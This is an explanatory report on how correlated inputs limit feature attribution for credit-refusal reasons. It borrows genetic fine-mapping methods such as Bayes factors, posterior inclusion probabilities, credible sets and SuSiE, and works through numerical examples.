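# Correlated inputs and the limits of feature attribution, with methods from genetic fine-mapping

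## Background: attributing decisions and locating causal variants

Feature attribution methods explain an individual decision of a predictive model by giving each input a score for its part in that decision. The scores become hard to interpret when several inputs contain overlapping information.

A lender uses a model to predict default from a dozen facts about an applicant, including monthly income and the debt-to-income ratio, which is monthly debt payments divided by monthly income. An applicant who earns $3,000 a month and pays $1,350 on debts has a ratio of 45%. The model puts this applicant's risk above the lender's cutoff, and the lender refuses the loan. Because income is the denominator of the ratio, a change in income changes both inputs. If the applicant's income rose to $4,500 and the debt payments stayed the same, the ratio would fall to 30%, and both inputs would improve. It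 is unclear which of the two was the main reason for the refusal.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a creditor that refuses an application to give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The sample checklist in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the responsible agency, lists "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "Excessive obligations in relation to income" separately. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and that the creditor not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

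The rules allow more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender may, for example, choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. According to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), turning these suggestions into a formal definition risks misleading precision, because the legal concept is ambiguous. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew its 2022 and 2023 circulars on complex algorithms, but a 2026 revision of Regulation B kept the notice requirement (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026).

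### Methods of attribution

With an old-fashioned scorecard the lender's task is easy. The score is a sum of points, and anyone can see where the applicant lost them. A neural network or a large ensemble of decision trees has no such points, so developers turn to attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the field, which has four main families:

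- Gradient methods measure how steeply the model's output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. (For an image, the scores drawn over the picture make a saliency map.)
- Removal and masking methods delete an input, or swap in a neutral value, and record how far the output moves.
- Shapley methods borrow a rule from game theory for dividing joint winnings among players: they add the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and credit each input with the average change that follows its arrival.
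- Local surrogate methods fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the complex model's behaviour around the case in question and take the scores from the simple model.

These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. They trace much of the disagreement to assumptions that users rarely see, such as what it means for an input to be absent.

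Correlated inputs cause trouble even within one method. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the bank Wells Fargo, used data on 50,000 simulated credit-card customers. Lenders typically collect several measures of the same underlying trait, so two of the ten inputs counted credit inquiries, one over the past 12 months and one over the past 24. In the neural network trained on these data, the 12-month count ranked second in importance and the 24-month count ranked last. Nair and colleagues then took one refused applicant and divided the difference in score from an approved reference profile among the inputs. The 12-month count received 31% of the difference and the 24-month count less than 6%, although the applicant was further from the reference on the 24-month count. They acknowledge that recent inquiries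 may really matter more, or that the split may be an artefact of the correlation. The two attributions do not show which explanation is right. Their remedy was to merge the two counts into one factor, "inquiries", which received 36%.

### Variants, association studies and linkage disequilibrium

Geneticists have the same problem on a larger scale. Any two human genomes differ in millions of places. A position where people differ is called a variant, and the most common kind is the single-nucleotide polymorphism (SNP), a change of one DNA letter.

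A genome-wide association study searches for genetic variants associated with a disease or trait. To study a disease, researchers take DNA from many people with it and many without it, read perhaps a million SNPs in each person, and test whether one version of each SNP is more common among the patients. So many tests would produce many false positives at ordinary standards of evidence, so by convention an association counts only if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than once in 20 million tests.

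The researchers test each variant separately, but people inherit variants together in long stretches of DNA. When an egg or sperm cell forms, the parent's two copies of a chromosome exchange segments at only a few points, so two variants that lie close together nearly always stay together. Over many generations these exchanges weaken the correlation between variants, quickly for distant variants and very slowly for close neighbours. Geneticists call the correlation that remains across a population linkage disequilibrium, or LD.

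Suppose one variant in a region raises the risk of a disease. People who carry the harmful version also tend to carry particular versions of its neighbours, so those versions are also more frequent among patients, and many of the neighbours may pass the threshold. On the standard plot, which shows strength of association against position in the genome, these variants form a tower of points over one stretch of a chromosome. The study has found a region, but any variant in the tower might be responsible. *Towards improved fine-mapping of candidate causal variants* (Li and Zhou, 2025) explains that picking the highest point is a poor way to choose among them. Random variation in the sample can lift a harmless neighbour above the causal variant, and so can a second causal variant nearby. If two variants always occur together in a sample, no analysis of that sample can separate them.

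Fine-mapping uses statistics to narrow the region down. Analysts typically model together all variants within about a million DNA letters of an associated one. Most current methods return the probability that each variant is causal. They also return credible sets, which are short lists that each contain at least one causal variant with a stated probability, such as 95%.

### Three questions about one refusal

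The parallel with the loan is close, but a geneticist wants to learn about biology and uses the statistical model only as an instrument. The refused applicant wants to learn about the model. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, argue that feature importance is a family of questions, and they tell its members apart by working out what it would mean, under each, for an input to be irrelevant. Three questions matter for correlated inputs:

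1. What does this fitted model use? (Did the lender's model respond to the applicant's income, to the ratio, or to both?)
2. What would other equally accurate models use? (Had the lender trained on a different sample of past customers, would income still have outranked the ratio?)
3. What causes the outcome in the world? (Do low incomes make people default, or do heavy debts?)

Correlation in the data does not limit what a lender can find out about its own fitted model. Once trained, the model is a fixed function, and Raskutti and colleagues define relevance to such a function without reference to a data distribution. The lender can enter the application again with a higher income and the same ratio, then with the old income and a lower ratio, and compare the outputs. Some of these test cases will be odd. For example, if an applicant's income rises by half while the ratio stays at 45%, their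 debt must also have risen by half. Nair and colleagues warn that a model is unreliable on combinations of inputs unlike those in its training data. That is a good reason to distrust its forecast for such an applicant, but the output still shows what the model computes.

The model's own structure can make it hard to name a single main reason for a decision. Shanklin and colleagues describe a penalty that applies if either of two factors is adverse. For an applicant with both, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so a test that changes one factor at a time credits neither. The factors are redundant, meaning that any one of them would be enough to produce the decision, and this would be true even if they were uncorrelated among applicants. Shanklin and colleagues also give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points of risk, but only in combination,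 while late payments add 3 and inquiries 2.5. A Shapley method gives the interacting factors 2 points each. A notice with room for two reasons would therefore name late payments and inquiries, although correcting either interacting factor alone would have helped the applicant more.

Which feature contributes most also depends on the comparison group. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, follow a simulated applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. When they compared the applicant with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, delinquency contributed most to the score gap. When they kept the model and application the same but used passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more similar, and whose average use of credit was 27%, revolving credit use contributed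 most.

Some attribution methods deliberately use the correlations in the data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model of five-year mortality that did not include body mass index. Conditional Shapley values, which fill in missing inputs according to their correlation with those present, still gave body mass index some of the credit. Marginal Shapley values, which fill in missing inputs independently, gave it none. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for explaining loan refusals. On data from the lending site LendingClub, they set each method's highest-ranked inputs to their averages, and the predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. With a linear model, this result follows almost directly from the definitions, so it illustrates the difference between the methods more than it tests it.

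Correlation is the main difficulty in answering the question about other equally accurate models. If income and the ratio carry nearly the same information about default, one model can rely on income and another on the ratio, and both will predict about equally well. Which input a model relies on then depends on the training procedure. Chen and colleagues contrast two standard kinds of linear regression. The lasso tends to pick a few inputs from a correlated group, while the elastic net spreads the weight across the group. An attribution for a lasso model might correctly give all the credit to income, but the applicant would still not know whether next year's model would do the same.

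It is also not obvious what the right scores would be. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) defends giving credit to several correlated inputs at once when each carries the same predictive signal. Scores that measure only what each input adds to the rest can miss that signal. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of a credit file with two identical indicators of one delinquency. Each adds nothing once the other is known, so both receive zero, even though the delinquency is informative.

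Correlation also limits what anyone can learn about causes. An analyst who wants to separate the effect of low income from that of heavy debt needs borrowers who have only one of the two, and a stronger correlation leaves fewer of them. Attribution scores are a risky substitute for that analysis. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) describes how the importance of an input with a true effect tends to spread over its correlated neighbours, and includes a simulated example in which a tree-based method gave the highest scores to pure noise inputs. Spreading can still help identify inputs with true effects. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a lasso. Conditional Shapley values, the kind that had credited an input outside the mortality model, recovered more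 of the 40 genes than marginal ones did.

Even perfectly separating income from debt would not rule out unrecorded causes, such as an illness that cuts earnings and also raises bills. Li and Zhou make a similar distinction in genetics between statistical and biological causes. A fine-mapped variant is causal in a statistical sense, meaning that it probably explains the association if the model's assumptions hold, but showing that it has a biological role takes experiments.

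### Sets of candidates in place of scores

This report examines a proposal to present attributions in the form used in fine-mapping. Instead of giving each input a score, an analyst would report sets of candidate inputs, each with a stated probability that it contains at least one input that matters. For the refused loan, one set might contain income and the debt-to-income ratio, with a probability of 95%, and another might contain only recent late payments. The applicant would learn that affordability mattered, but that the evidence does not show whether income, the ratio or both were responsible.

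This goes further than the grouping that Nair and colleagues used. They chose their groups beforehand, based on what the inputs measure and how strongly they correlate, and their merged scores came with no probability. In fine-mapping, the data determine the sets, and a set can shrink to a single variant when the evidence is strong enough. The probability can also be checked, because about 95 in 100 sets reported at 95% should contain a causal variant.

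The difficulty is defining what the probability describes. For causes in the world, it would describe the uncertainty left by limited data, as in genetics. For other equally accurate models, it would have to describe how the choice of inputs varies across training runs or samples. A fitted model has no such uncertainty, because the lender can run it on any application, and the only doubt concerns tests not yet run. If either income or the ratio would have been enough for a refusal, the answer should include both, as a fact about the model. US law requires the factors actually scored, so a lender that replied "income or the ratio, with 95% probability" would be giving a probability for something it could determine by testing the model.

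## How linkage disequilibrium hides one causal variant

The simplest case for fine-mapping is a region where exactly one variant affects the trait. Even then, a correlated neighbour often shows the stronger association. How often this happens depends on the strength of the causal variant's signal and on the correlation between the two variants.

### When a neighbour scores higher

An association study gives each variant a z-score, its estimated effect divided by the estimate's standard error. For a variant with no association, the z-score varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The usual significance threshold of one chance in 20 million corresponds to a z-score of about 5.45 in either direction.

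Let λ be the causal variant's expected z-score, and let r be its correlation, among the people in the study, with a neighbour that has no effect of its own. (We can assume r is positive, because its sign depends only on which version of each variant the analyst counts.) People tend to inherit the two variants together, so a test of the neighbour alone picks up part of the causal variant's effect, and the neighbour's expected z-score is rλ. *MARS*, a paper on a method of association testing, gives this result and the correlation between the random errors in the two scores, which is also r. The errors are correlated because the same people, with nearly the same genotypes, contribute to both scores.

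The chance that the neighbour scores higher follows from the difference between the two scores:

1. On average the causal variant is ahead by λ − rλ, or (1 − r)λ.
2. Each score has variance 1 and their covariance is r, so the difference has variance 1 + 1 − 2r, or 2(1 − r).
3. The neighbour scores higher when the difference is negative. Dividing the average lead by its standard deviation gives the probability of this as Φ(−λ√((1 − r)/2)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

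A higher correlation reduces the noise in the comparison, but it reduces the causal variant's lead faster.

Suppose λ is 6, which gives the causal variant about a 70% chance of passing the threshold. A neighbour with r = 0.95 has an expected score of 5.7 and will outscore the causal variant in about 17% of studies. At r = 0.99, the expected score is 5.94 and the neighbour will outscore the causal variant in about 34% of studies. Real regions often contain many close neighbours. With 20 of them, all correlated at 0.99 with the causal variant and with each other, the causal variant would have the top score only about 13% of the time.

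A larger study helps only slowly, because λ² is proportional to the sample size in the formula that *A conditional gene-based association framework integrating isoform-level eQTL data* uses. Doubling λ therefore takes four times as many people. Cutting the 34% to 5% requires a λ of about 23.3, or about 15 times the original sample. At r = 0.95, three times the sample would be enough. Udler, Tyrer and Easton (2010), in *Evaluating the power to discriminate between highly correlated SNPs*, estimated that separating a functional variant from its correlated neighbours typically takes one to four times the sample needed to detect the association, but the pair at r = 0.99 is harder to separate than that typical case.

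At r = 1 the two scores are identical in every sample, so no sample is large enough to tell the variants apart. Perfect correlation is common in real data. In the worked example in *Fine-mapping*, an online tutorial, which uses data from 503 people, four variants within about 5,300 DNA letters of each other have exactly the same estimated effect, standard error and z-score. A stepwise method, which adds variants to a model one at a time, will include one of two identical variants, after which the other adds nothing. As Li and Zhou point out, the method has a 50% chance of missing the causal one.

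An analyst might instead put both variants into one regression, which estimates the effect of each with the other held fixed. The neighbour's expected z-score correctly falls to 0. But only people who carry one variant without the other help to separate the two effects, and there are few of them, so the causal variant's expected z-score also falls, from λ to λ√(1 − r²). With λ = 6, it drops to 1.9 at r = 0.95 and to 0.8 at r = 0.99. An analyst who kept only the significant variants would probably discard both, even though the region has a strong association. The two identical delinquency indicators in Sudjianto and Burakov's credit file both received zero for much the same reason.

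### From z-scores to a credible set

In the Bayesian approach, the analyst keeps both variants and calculates the probability that each is the causal one. If a region has 1,000 variants and exactly one is causal, there are 1,000 possible explanations of the data. The analyst measures how well each explanation fits, then converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1.

The measure of fit comes from Wakefield (2007), in *A Bayesian Measure of the Probability of False Discovery in Genetic Epidemiology*, who wanted to judge whether a reported association was real. Wakefield compares two hypotheses about one variant. If the variant has no effect, its estimated effect varies around 0 with variance V, the square of the standard error. If it has an effect, the size is unknown, and Wakefield assumes that possible effects follow a normal distribution around 0 with variance W. The estimate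 then varies around 0 with the larger variance V + W. The approximate Bayes factor (ABF) is the ratio of the two probability densities at the estimate that the study obtained. Wakefield prints it in favour of no effect. Turned over, so that large values favour an effect, it is

ABF = √(1 − s) × exp(s × z²/2), with s = W/(V + W).

The shrinkage factor s approaches 1 as the study grows and V falls. The analyst has to choose W. In one of Wakefield's examples, the analyst is 95% confident that the relative risk lies between 2/3 and 3/2, which makes W about 0.043 on the logarithmic scale. With a standard error of 0.07, s is then about 0.9. In another of Wakefield's examples, which uses a wider prior, an estimated relative risk of 1.32 with a standard error of 0.10 gives a factor of about 9 in favour of an effect.

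The formula needs only an estimate and a standard error for each variant. Research groups often publish these when privacy rules prevent them from sharing individual genomes.

The correlation r does not appear in the formula because the scores of neighbouring variants cancel out of the ratio. Suppose that variant A is the only causal variant and has a z-score of 6. A neighbour's score will then vary around 6r, however large A's true effect is. It would also vary around 6r if A had no effect and had reached 6 by chance, so the neighbour's score adds no evidence about whether A has an effect. Correlation still affects the result through the z-scores, because highly correlated variants have similar scores and so similar Bayes factors. The cancellation depends on there being only one causal variant, so methods for several causal variants need the correlations explicitly.

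The analyst then divides each variant's Bayes factor by the sum of all the Bayes factors in the region to get the variant's posterior inclusion probability (PIP). This assumes that every variant was equally likely to be causal beforehand, though analysts can also weight the variants unequally. To build a 95% credible set, the analyst sorts the variants by PIP and adds them from the top until the total reaches 0.95. Li and Zhou note that researchers originally required a credible set to contain all the causal variants, whereas in recent work they require at least one. The two definitions are equivalent when there is only one causal variant.

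If variant A is causal with λ = 6, and its neighbours B and C have correlations of 0.95 and 0.5 with it, the expected z-scores of A, B and C are 6, 5.7 and 3. This example uses those scores and a shrinkage factor of 0.9 for each variant.

| Variant | z-score | Bayes factor | PIP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3.4 million | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| B | 5.7 | 0.71 million | 0.17 | 0.999996 |
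| C | 3 | 18 | 0.000004 | 1 |

A's PIP is below 0.95, so the 95% credible set contains both A and B. The set's total probability is well above 95% because the analyst has to add all of B's probability or none of it. The 17% above was the chance, before the study, that a neighbour at r = 0.95 would score higher, and it is unrelated to B's PIP of 0.17.

C's z-score of 3 (p ≈ 0.003) and Bayes factor of 18 are evidence that C is associated with the disease, but A's Bayes factor is almost 190,000 times larger. If only one of the three variants is causal, C is a very poor candidate, and its association is the kind we would expect from a variant that is only correlated with the causal one.

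The choice of W matters little here. LocusZoom, a tool for plotting association results, uses a simpler Bayes factor, exp(z²/2), which amounts to setting s to 1 and dropping the square root. It would give A and B PIPs of 0.85 and 0.15, so their ranking would not change. The course slides *Fine mapping and colocalization* note that these Bayes factors rise with the z-score, so the most significant variant almost always gets the highest PIP.

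The credible set therefore ranks the same variant first as a simple ranking does, but it also shows how much more likely that variant is to be causal than the others. If B's correlation with A were 0.99 and its score 5.94, the PIPs would be 0.58 for A and 0.42 for B. With 15 times the sample size, and both scores again at their expected values, A's PIP would exceed 0.99 and the set would contain only A.

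The method must also assume that the causal variant is among those tested. *Fine Mapping of Type 2 Diabetes Susceptibility Loci* lists this together with the assumption of a single causal variant. The output does not show when either assumption is false. Dividing by the total makes the PIPs add up to 1 in any region, even if the causal variant is missing from the data or no variant has an effect.

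Researchers still use this method alongside newer ones. *Genetic association and machine learning improve the prediction of type 1 diabetes*, a study from April 2026, applied it to the major histocompatibility complex, a region of immune genes. The researchers separated the signals there by stepwise analysis, then used Wakefield's Bayes factors to build a 95% set for each signal. Elsewhere in the genome, they used SuSiE, a regression method that allows for several causal variants.

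### How large the sets are

The size of a credible set depends heavily on signal strength. Van de Bunt, Cortes and colleagues measured this in *Evaluating the Performance of Fine-Mapping Strategies at Common Variant GWAS Loci* (2015), using simulated studies in which they knew the causal variant. They chose 1,000 random regions, each a million DNA letters long, and generated artificial genomes for each by recombining sequences from 85 people of European ancestry, which preserved the natural correlations between variants. They made one variant in the middle of each region causal. They then simulated ten studies of 1,000 patients and 1,000 healthy controls, combined the results, and built credible sets from Wakefield's Bayes factors.

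They repeated this with causal variants of different frequencies and strengths. The easiest to locate had a risk version that made up half of all copies in the population and multiplied the odds of disease by 1.5 per copy. The usual approximation gives a λ of about 20 for such a variant. In the simulation closest to ordinary practice, where a genotyping chip reads some variants and software infers the rest, the median 95% set contained one variant, and nine in ten sets contained fewer than 11.

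When the risk version had a frequency of 10% and multiplied the odds by 1.2, λ was about 5.5. The median 95% set grew to 15 variants, and in the worst tenth of regions the set contained about 96 or more. The median 99% set contained 24 variants, and in the worst tenth of regions it contained 183 or more. The power to detect such a variant was 58.5%, so it is fairly typical of signals that a study of this size only just finds. Set sizes varied widely among regions partly because of local correlation, since the strength and frequency of the causal variant were the same in all of them.

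The simulations also show that the top-scoring variant is an unreliable guide to the causal one. With complete sequence data, the top-scoring variant was causal in 79% of regions with the strong, common variant, but in only 2.4% of regions with the weakest variant tested, which had a frequency of 5% and an odds ratio of 1.1. More than 95% of the sets for this weakest variant had over 500 members. These last results are less worrying because researchers would rarely try to fine-map such a variant. With λ at about 2, fewer than one study in a thousand would detect it. A set of 500 is also reasonable when the data contain almost no information about which variant is causal.

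Before credible sets became standard, a common approach was to keep every variant whose squared correlation with the top-scoring variant exceeded some cutoff. For weaker signals this can produce shorter lists, but van de Bunt and colleagues found that they were often wrong. With the 10% variant and a cutoff of 0.9, 24% of the lists with fewer than ten members left out the causal variant. A fixed cutoff ignores the strength of the signal. At λ = 20 a neighbour with a correlation of 0.9 is easy to rule out, while at λ = 5.5 even more distant neighbours may remain plausible. The credible sets grew longer as the signal weakened, and their errors did not rise in the same way. The 95% sets contained the causal variant about 98% of the time. Hutchinson, Watson and Wallace (2020), in *Improving the coverage of credible sets in Bayesian genetic fine-mapping*, also found that in most situations such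 sets contain the causal variant more often than their stated level.

van de Bunt and colleagues then applied the method to real data on ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease that mainly affects the spine. The data covered 9,049 patients and 13,607 controls at 26 associated regions. The median 95% set had 20 variants, with a range from 1 to 295, and seven sets had fewer than ten. At the gene *FCGR2A*, even the 99% set contained only six variants. One of them changes the protein that the gene encodes, a receptor on immune cells, which makes it an obvious candidate for laboratory work.

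Nobody knows the causal variants in these regions, so the real data cannot show whether the sets were right. In 24 of the 26 regions, the set included the top variant from a larger analysis of the same disease. This is weak support, because the larger analysis shared most of its data with the smaller one and a top variant may not be causal.

### What a low PIP means

Variant C in the worked example had a low PIP because its score was far too weak to account for the region's association. A variant can also have a low PIP because it belongs to a large correlated group. Suppose ten variants always occur together, share a z-score of 20, and include the causal variant. Each then has a PIP of 0.1. Anyone who read the 0.1 as evidence against a variant would reject all ten, including the causal one. Collecting more data from the same population would not change these PIPs as long as the ten stayed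 perfectly correlated.

A PIP also depends on which other variants are in the analysis. If the worked example included a fourth variant, D, that always occurs together with A, the evidence that A has an effect would be as strong as before, with a Bayes factor of 3.4 million. But A's PIP would fall from 0.83 to 0.45, because D would be equally likely to be the causal variant, and B's would fall from 0.17 to 0.09. The PIPs of A and D would add up to only 0.91, so the 95% set would now need three variants.

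This makes a cutoff on individual PIPs risky. According to the *Fine-mapping* tutorial, researchers often consider a variant with a PIP above 0.5 a strong candidate. In the one-variant model, neither of two identical variants can have a PIP above 0.5. A researcher who used the cutoff to choose variants for laboratory tests would skip every region where the causal variant has a perfect copy, however strong the association.

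It is better to compare a variant's PIP with its probability before the study. In a region of 1,000 equally likely variants, each starts at 0.001, so a PIP of 0.1 means the data have made the variant 100 times more probable. C's probability fell from one in three to four in a million.

Attribution methods have a similar problem when they divide a score among correlated inputs. Nair and colleagues dealt with it by merging their two counts of credit inquiries. The equivalent in fine-mapping is to add up the PIPs. Those of the ten identical variants sum to 1, whereas ten PIPs like C's would sum to about 0.00004.

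## How fine-mapping separates several signals

If two variants in a region have effects, the single-variant calculation still divides a total probability of 1 among the variants, so the one with the weaker signal can get a probability close to zero. A method for several signals has to estimate how many there are and which variants could account for each.

### Four variables and two effects

Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression*, introduce the problem with a small example. An outcome depends on variables 1 and 4. Variable 2 is an exact copy of variable 1, variable 3 is an exact copy of variable 4, and there are no other correlations. The regression model is

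y = Xb + e,

where y is the outcome, the columns of X are the variables x₁, x₂ and so on, b lists their true coefficients, and e is random noise. An effect variable is one whose true coefficient is not zero. No amount of data can show that variable 1 has an effect and variable 2 does not, but enough data can establish that

(b₁ ≠ 0 or b₂ ≠ 0) and (b₃ ≠ 0 or b₄ ≠ 0).

Most variable selection methods do not produce a statement of this kind. The lasso fits the data while penalising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Splitting an effect of 1 between two identical variables as 1 and 0, or as 0.5 and 0.5, gives the same fit and the same sum, so the lasso does not favour either split. In practice, the software tends to return one variable from each pair. If its choice is arbitrary, it has a one in four chance of returning variables 1 and 4, and the output does not show that the other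 three combinations fit equally well.

The elastic net adds a penalty on the squared coefficients, which is smallest when identical variables share an effect equally (0.5² + 0.5² is half of 1² + 0²). It therefore selects all four variables. Read literally, this selection means that all four have effects, which is false.

Selective inference calculates p-values that account for the data having been used to choose the variables, and tests whether a selected variable's coefficient is zero within the selected model. If variables 3 and 4 are identical, a model containing variable 3 instead of variable 4 gives an equally large coefficient and an equally small p-value. *Selective inference for a toy example*, a notebook from Wang and colleagues' research group, the Stephens Lab in Chicago, is meant to demonstrate this. The procedure selected variables 1 and 3, with p-values of 0.003 and below 0.001,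 and the lab calls variable 3 a false selection. But the software rejected identical columns, so the code added a little noise to variables 2 and 4 after generating the outcome. This made variable 3 the better match for the outcome, so selecting it was correct. The argument still holds for exact copies.

Methods that control the false discovery rate limit the expected share of selected variables that have no effect. Variables 1 and 2 each have only a 50% chance of being the effect variable, so selecting either would risk too many errors. The same is true of variables 3 and 4. These methods therefore select nothing, however strong the two signals are.

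With enough data, a Bayesian analysis of every combination of variables correctly assigns a probability of about 0.25 to each of {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. Most software then condenses these results into one PIP per variable, about 0.5 for all four. These PIPs are correct, but they do not show that variables 1 and 2 are alternatives. A different data set could produce the same PIPs by supporting only {1, 2} and {3, 4}, with a probability of 0.5 each, in which case variables 1 and 2 would either both have effects or both have none.

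An analyst could also merge the correlated variables before fitting a model, as Nair and colleagues did with their two counts of credit inquiries. That would work here, but Wang and colleagues object that in general it requires ad hoc decisions about which variables to merge and how many groups to form.

### Two definitions of a credible set

Wang and colleagues use the newer definition of a credible set, which requires the set to contain at least one effect variable. A set of every variable in the region would usually meet this definition, so they aim for as many sets as the data support, each as small as possible. In the example, the answer is two sets, {1, 2} and {3, 4}.

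CAVIAR, a fine-mapping program from 2014, uses the older definition, under which a single set must contain all the effect variables. The four combinations in the example are equally probable, so the set must cover them all and is {1, 2, 3, 4}. The set does not show that there are two signals, or that variable 1 is an alternative to 2 but not to 3.

Wang and colleagues also argue that the older goal of including every variable with an effect is unattainable without strong assumptions, because a finite sample can never rule out that a variable has a tiny effect. Only a set of all the variables is certain to leave none out. Their definition avoids this problem, but under it a variable outside every credible set may still have an effect that the data were too weak to reveal.

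### The sum of single effects

Their model, SuSiE (the "sum of single effects"), builds the list of coefficients b out of simpler lists:

b = b₁ + b₂ + … + b_L.

Here each b_l is a whole list of coefficients, one for every variable, in which exactly one entry is not zero. With L = 2, the truth in the four-variable example is (β₁, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, β₄), where β₁ and β₄ are the sizes of the two effects. The model treats two things about each single effect as unknown:

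- Its position, meaning which variable has the non-zero entry. Every variable is equally likely beforehand, unless the analyst has reason to weight them differently.
- Its size, which has a normal prior distribution around 0 with variance σ²₀ₗ.

If two single effects fall on the same variable, their sizes add, so L is the maximum number of effect variables. With L = 1, the model is the single-variant calculation from the previous section.

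A single effect is easy to estimate when the others are known: subtract their contributions from the outcome and apply the single-variant calculation to what remains. None of the effects is known at the start, so the fitting algorithm, iterative Bayesian stepwise selection, goes round them repeatedly:

1. Set the estimates of all L single effects to zero.
2. For single effect l, calculate the residuals, r_l = y − X × (the sum of the current estimates of the other single effects).
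3. Fit a single-effect regression to these residuals. To do this, regress r_l on each variable separately and convert the results into probabilities as in the single-variant calculation. The result is α_lj, the probability that variable j is the one responsible for effect l. The same regressions give μ_lj, the expected size of the effect if j is responsible.
4. Update the estimate of effect l, so that its coefficient for each variable j is α_lj × μ_lj.
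5. Go on to the next single effect. After the last one, return to the first, and stop when a full pass makes almost no difference.

Suppose that the true coefficients in the example are 1 for variable 1 and 0.5 for variable 4, that all the variables have the same variance, and that the sample is large enough to make random error negligible. With L = 2, the algorithm runs as follows.

For single effect 1, the residuals are y. The estimated coefficient is 1 for variables 1 and 2, and 0.5 for variables 3 and 4. The Bayes factors of variables 1 and 2 are equal and far larger than the others, so the probabilities are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The update gives variables 1 and 2 a coefficient of 0.5 each.

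For single effect 2, the algorithm first subtracts 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ from y. Because x₁ and x₂ are identical, this sum equals x₁, so the subtraction removes all of variable 1's contribution even though the algorithm has not chosen between variables 1 and 2. The remainder is 0.5x₄ plus noise. Variables 3 and 4 now each get a probability of 0.5 and a coefficient of 0.25.

The second pass changes nothing, so the algorithm stops. It outputs one list of probabilities for each single effect, and these lists give the 95% sets {1, 2} and {3, 4}.

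Ordinary forward selection performs the same regressions but keeps only the best-fitting variable at each step, so it would have picked one variable from each pair arbitrarily.

To obtain a PIP for variable j, SuSiE combines its probabilities across the single effects:

PIP_j = 1 − (1 − α₁ⱼ)(1 − α₂ⱼ)…(1 − α_Lj).

The product is the probability that none of the single effects falls on variable j. For variable 1 the formula gives 1 − (0.5 × 1) = 0.5, as before. But SuSiE also returns the separate lists, which show that variables 1 and 2 are alternatives.

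The formula multiplies the probabilities because the algorithm approximates the exact Bayesian answer by treating the L single effects as independent given the data. Within each single effect, the variables' probabilities still sum to one, so a higher probability for one variable means a lower total for the rest. Earlier fast approximations treated the individual variables as independent and often selected at most one of two identical variables. SuSiE gives two identical variables equal probabilities after every step if their prior probabilities are equal.

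### Surplus effects and purity

The analyst has to choose L without knowing the number of effect variables, but setting L too high does little harm. In a region of 1,000 variants, a surplus single effect has nothing left to explain, so its probability spreads almost evenly, at about 0.001 per variant. This would raise a PIP of 0.5 to only about 0.5005. The 95% set for the surplus effect would contain about 950 variants, too many to be useful.

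SuSiE removes such sets with a purity filter. The purity of a set is the smallest absolute correlation between any two of its members, and Wang and colleagues discard sets with a purity below 0.5. They call this threshold somewhat arbitrary, but most sets in their simulations had a purity either above 0.95 or below 0.05, so other thresholds would have given much the same results. SuSiE can also estimate the prior variance σ²₀ₗ of each single effect from the data. For a surplus effect the estimate is usually at or near zero, which switches the effect off. The defaults in the software's June 2026 manual, *Sum of Single Effects Linear Regression* (Wang, Zou and colleagues), are an L of 10, a purity threshold of 0.5 and estimated prior variances.

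Stephens Lab's *Fine-mapping example* shows typical output for a simulated region with three causal variants. SuSiE returned three sets of 1, 2 and 27 variants, with purities of 1, 0.98 and 0.87. Each set contained one causal variant, so one was identified exactly, while another remained among 27 candidates.

### When the strongest association is not causal

Two causal variants can produce a misleading peak between them. In a simulated example from Wang and colleagues, two of 1,000 variants are causal, but a third has the strongest association. They selected the example from their simulations to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how often this happens. Wang's *A pedagogical example of fine-mapping problem* gives the correlation between the two causal variants as 0.32, and the top variant's correlations with them as 0.32 and −0.54.

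Suppose, for example, that the causal variants have effects of 1 and −1 in standardised units. Tested separately, each shows an association of only 0.68 in size, because the two are positively correlated and their opposite effects partly cancel. The top variant has no effect of its own, but its association is 0.86, with 0.32 coming from its correlation with one causal variant and 0.54 from its correlation with the other. Both contributions are positive because a negative correlation with a variant whose effect is negative adds to the association.

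Forward selection would choose the top variant, which is not causal, and keep it. After one pass, SuSiE was also wrong. Its set of 24 variants included the top variant but neither of the causal ones. The set had a purity of 0.78, so it would have passed the purity filter, which checks how correlated the variants are but not whether any of them is causal.

Later passes corrected the mistake. When the algorithm returned to the first single effect, the other single effects had already begun to account for the causal variants, so the top variant had less left to explain. If the effects are 1 and −1, as assumed above, and three single effects each settle on one variant, the top variant's estimated coefficient falls from 0.86 in the first pass to 0.54 in the second and 0.35 in the third. In the simulation, the set around the top variant had disappeared after ten passes. Two sets remained, each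 containing one of the causal variants. One had 3 variants and a purity of 0.85, and the other had 37 variants and a purity of 0.97.

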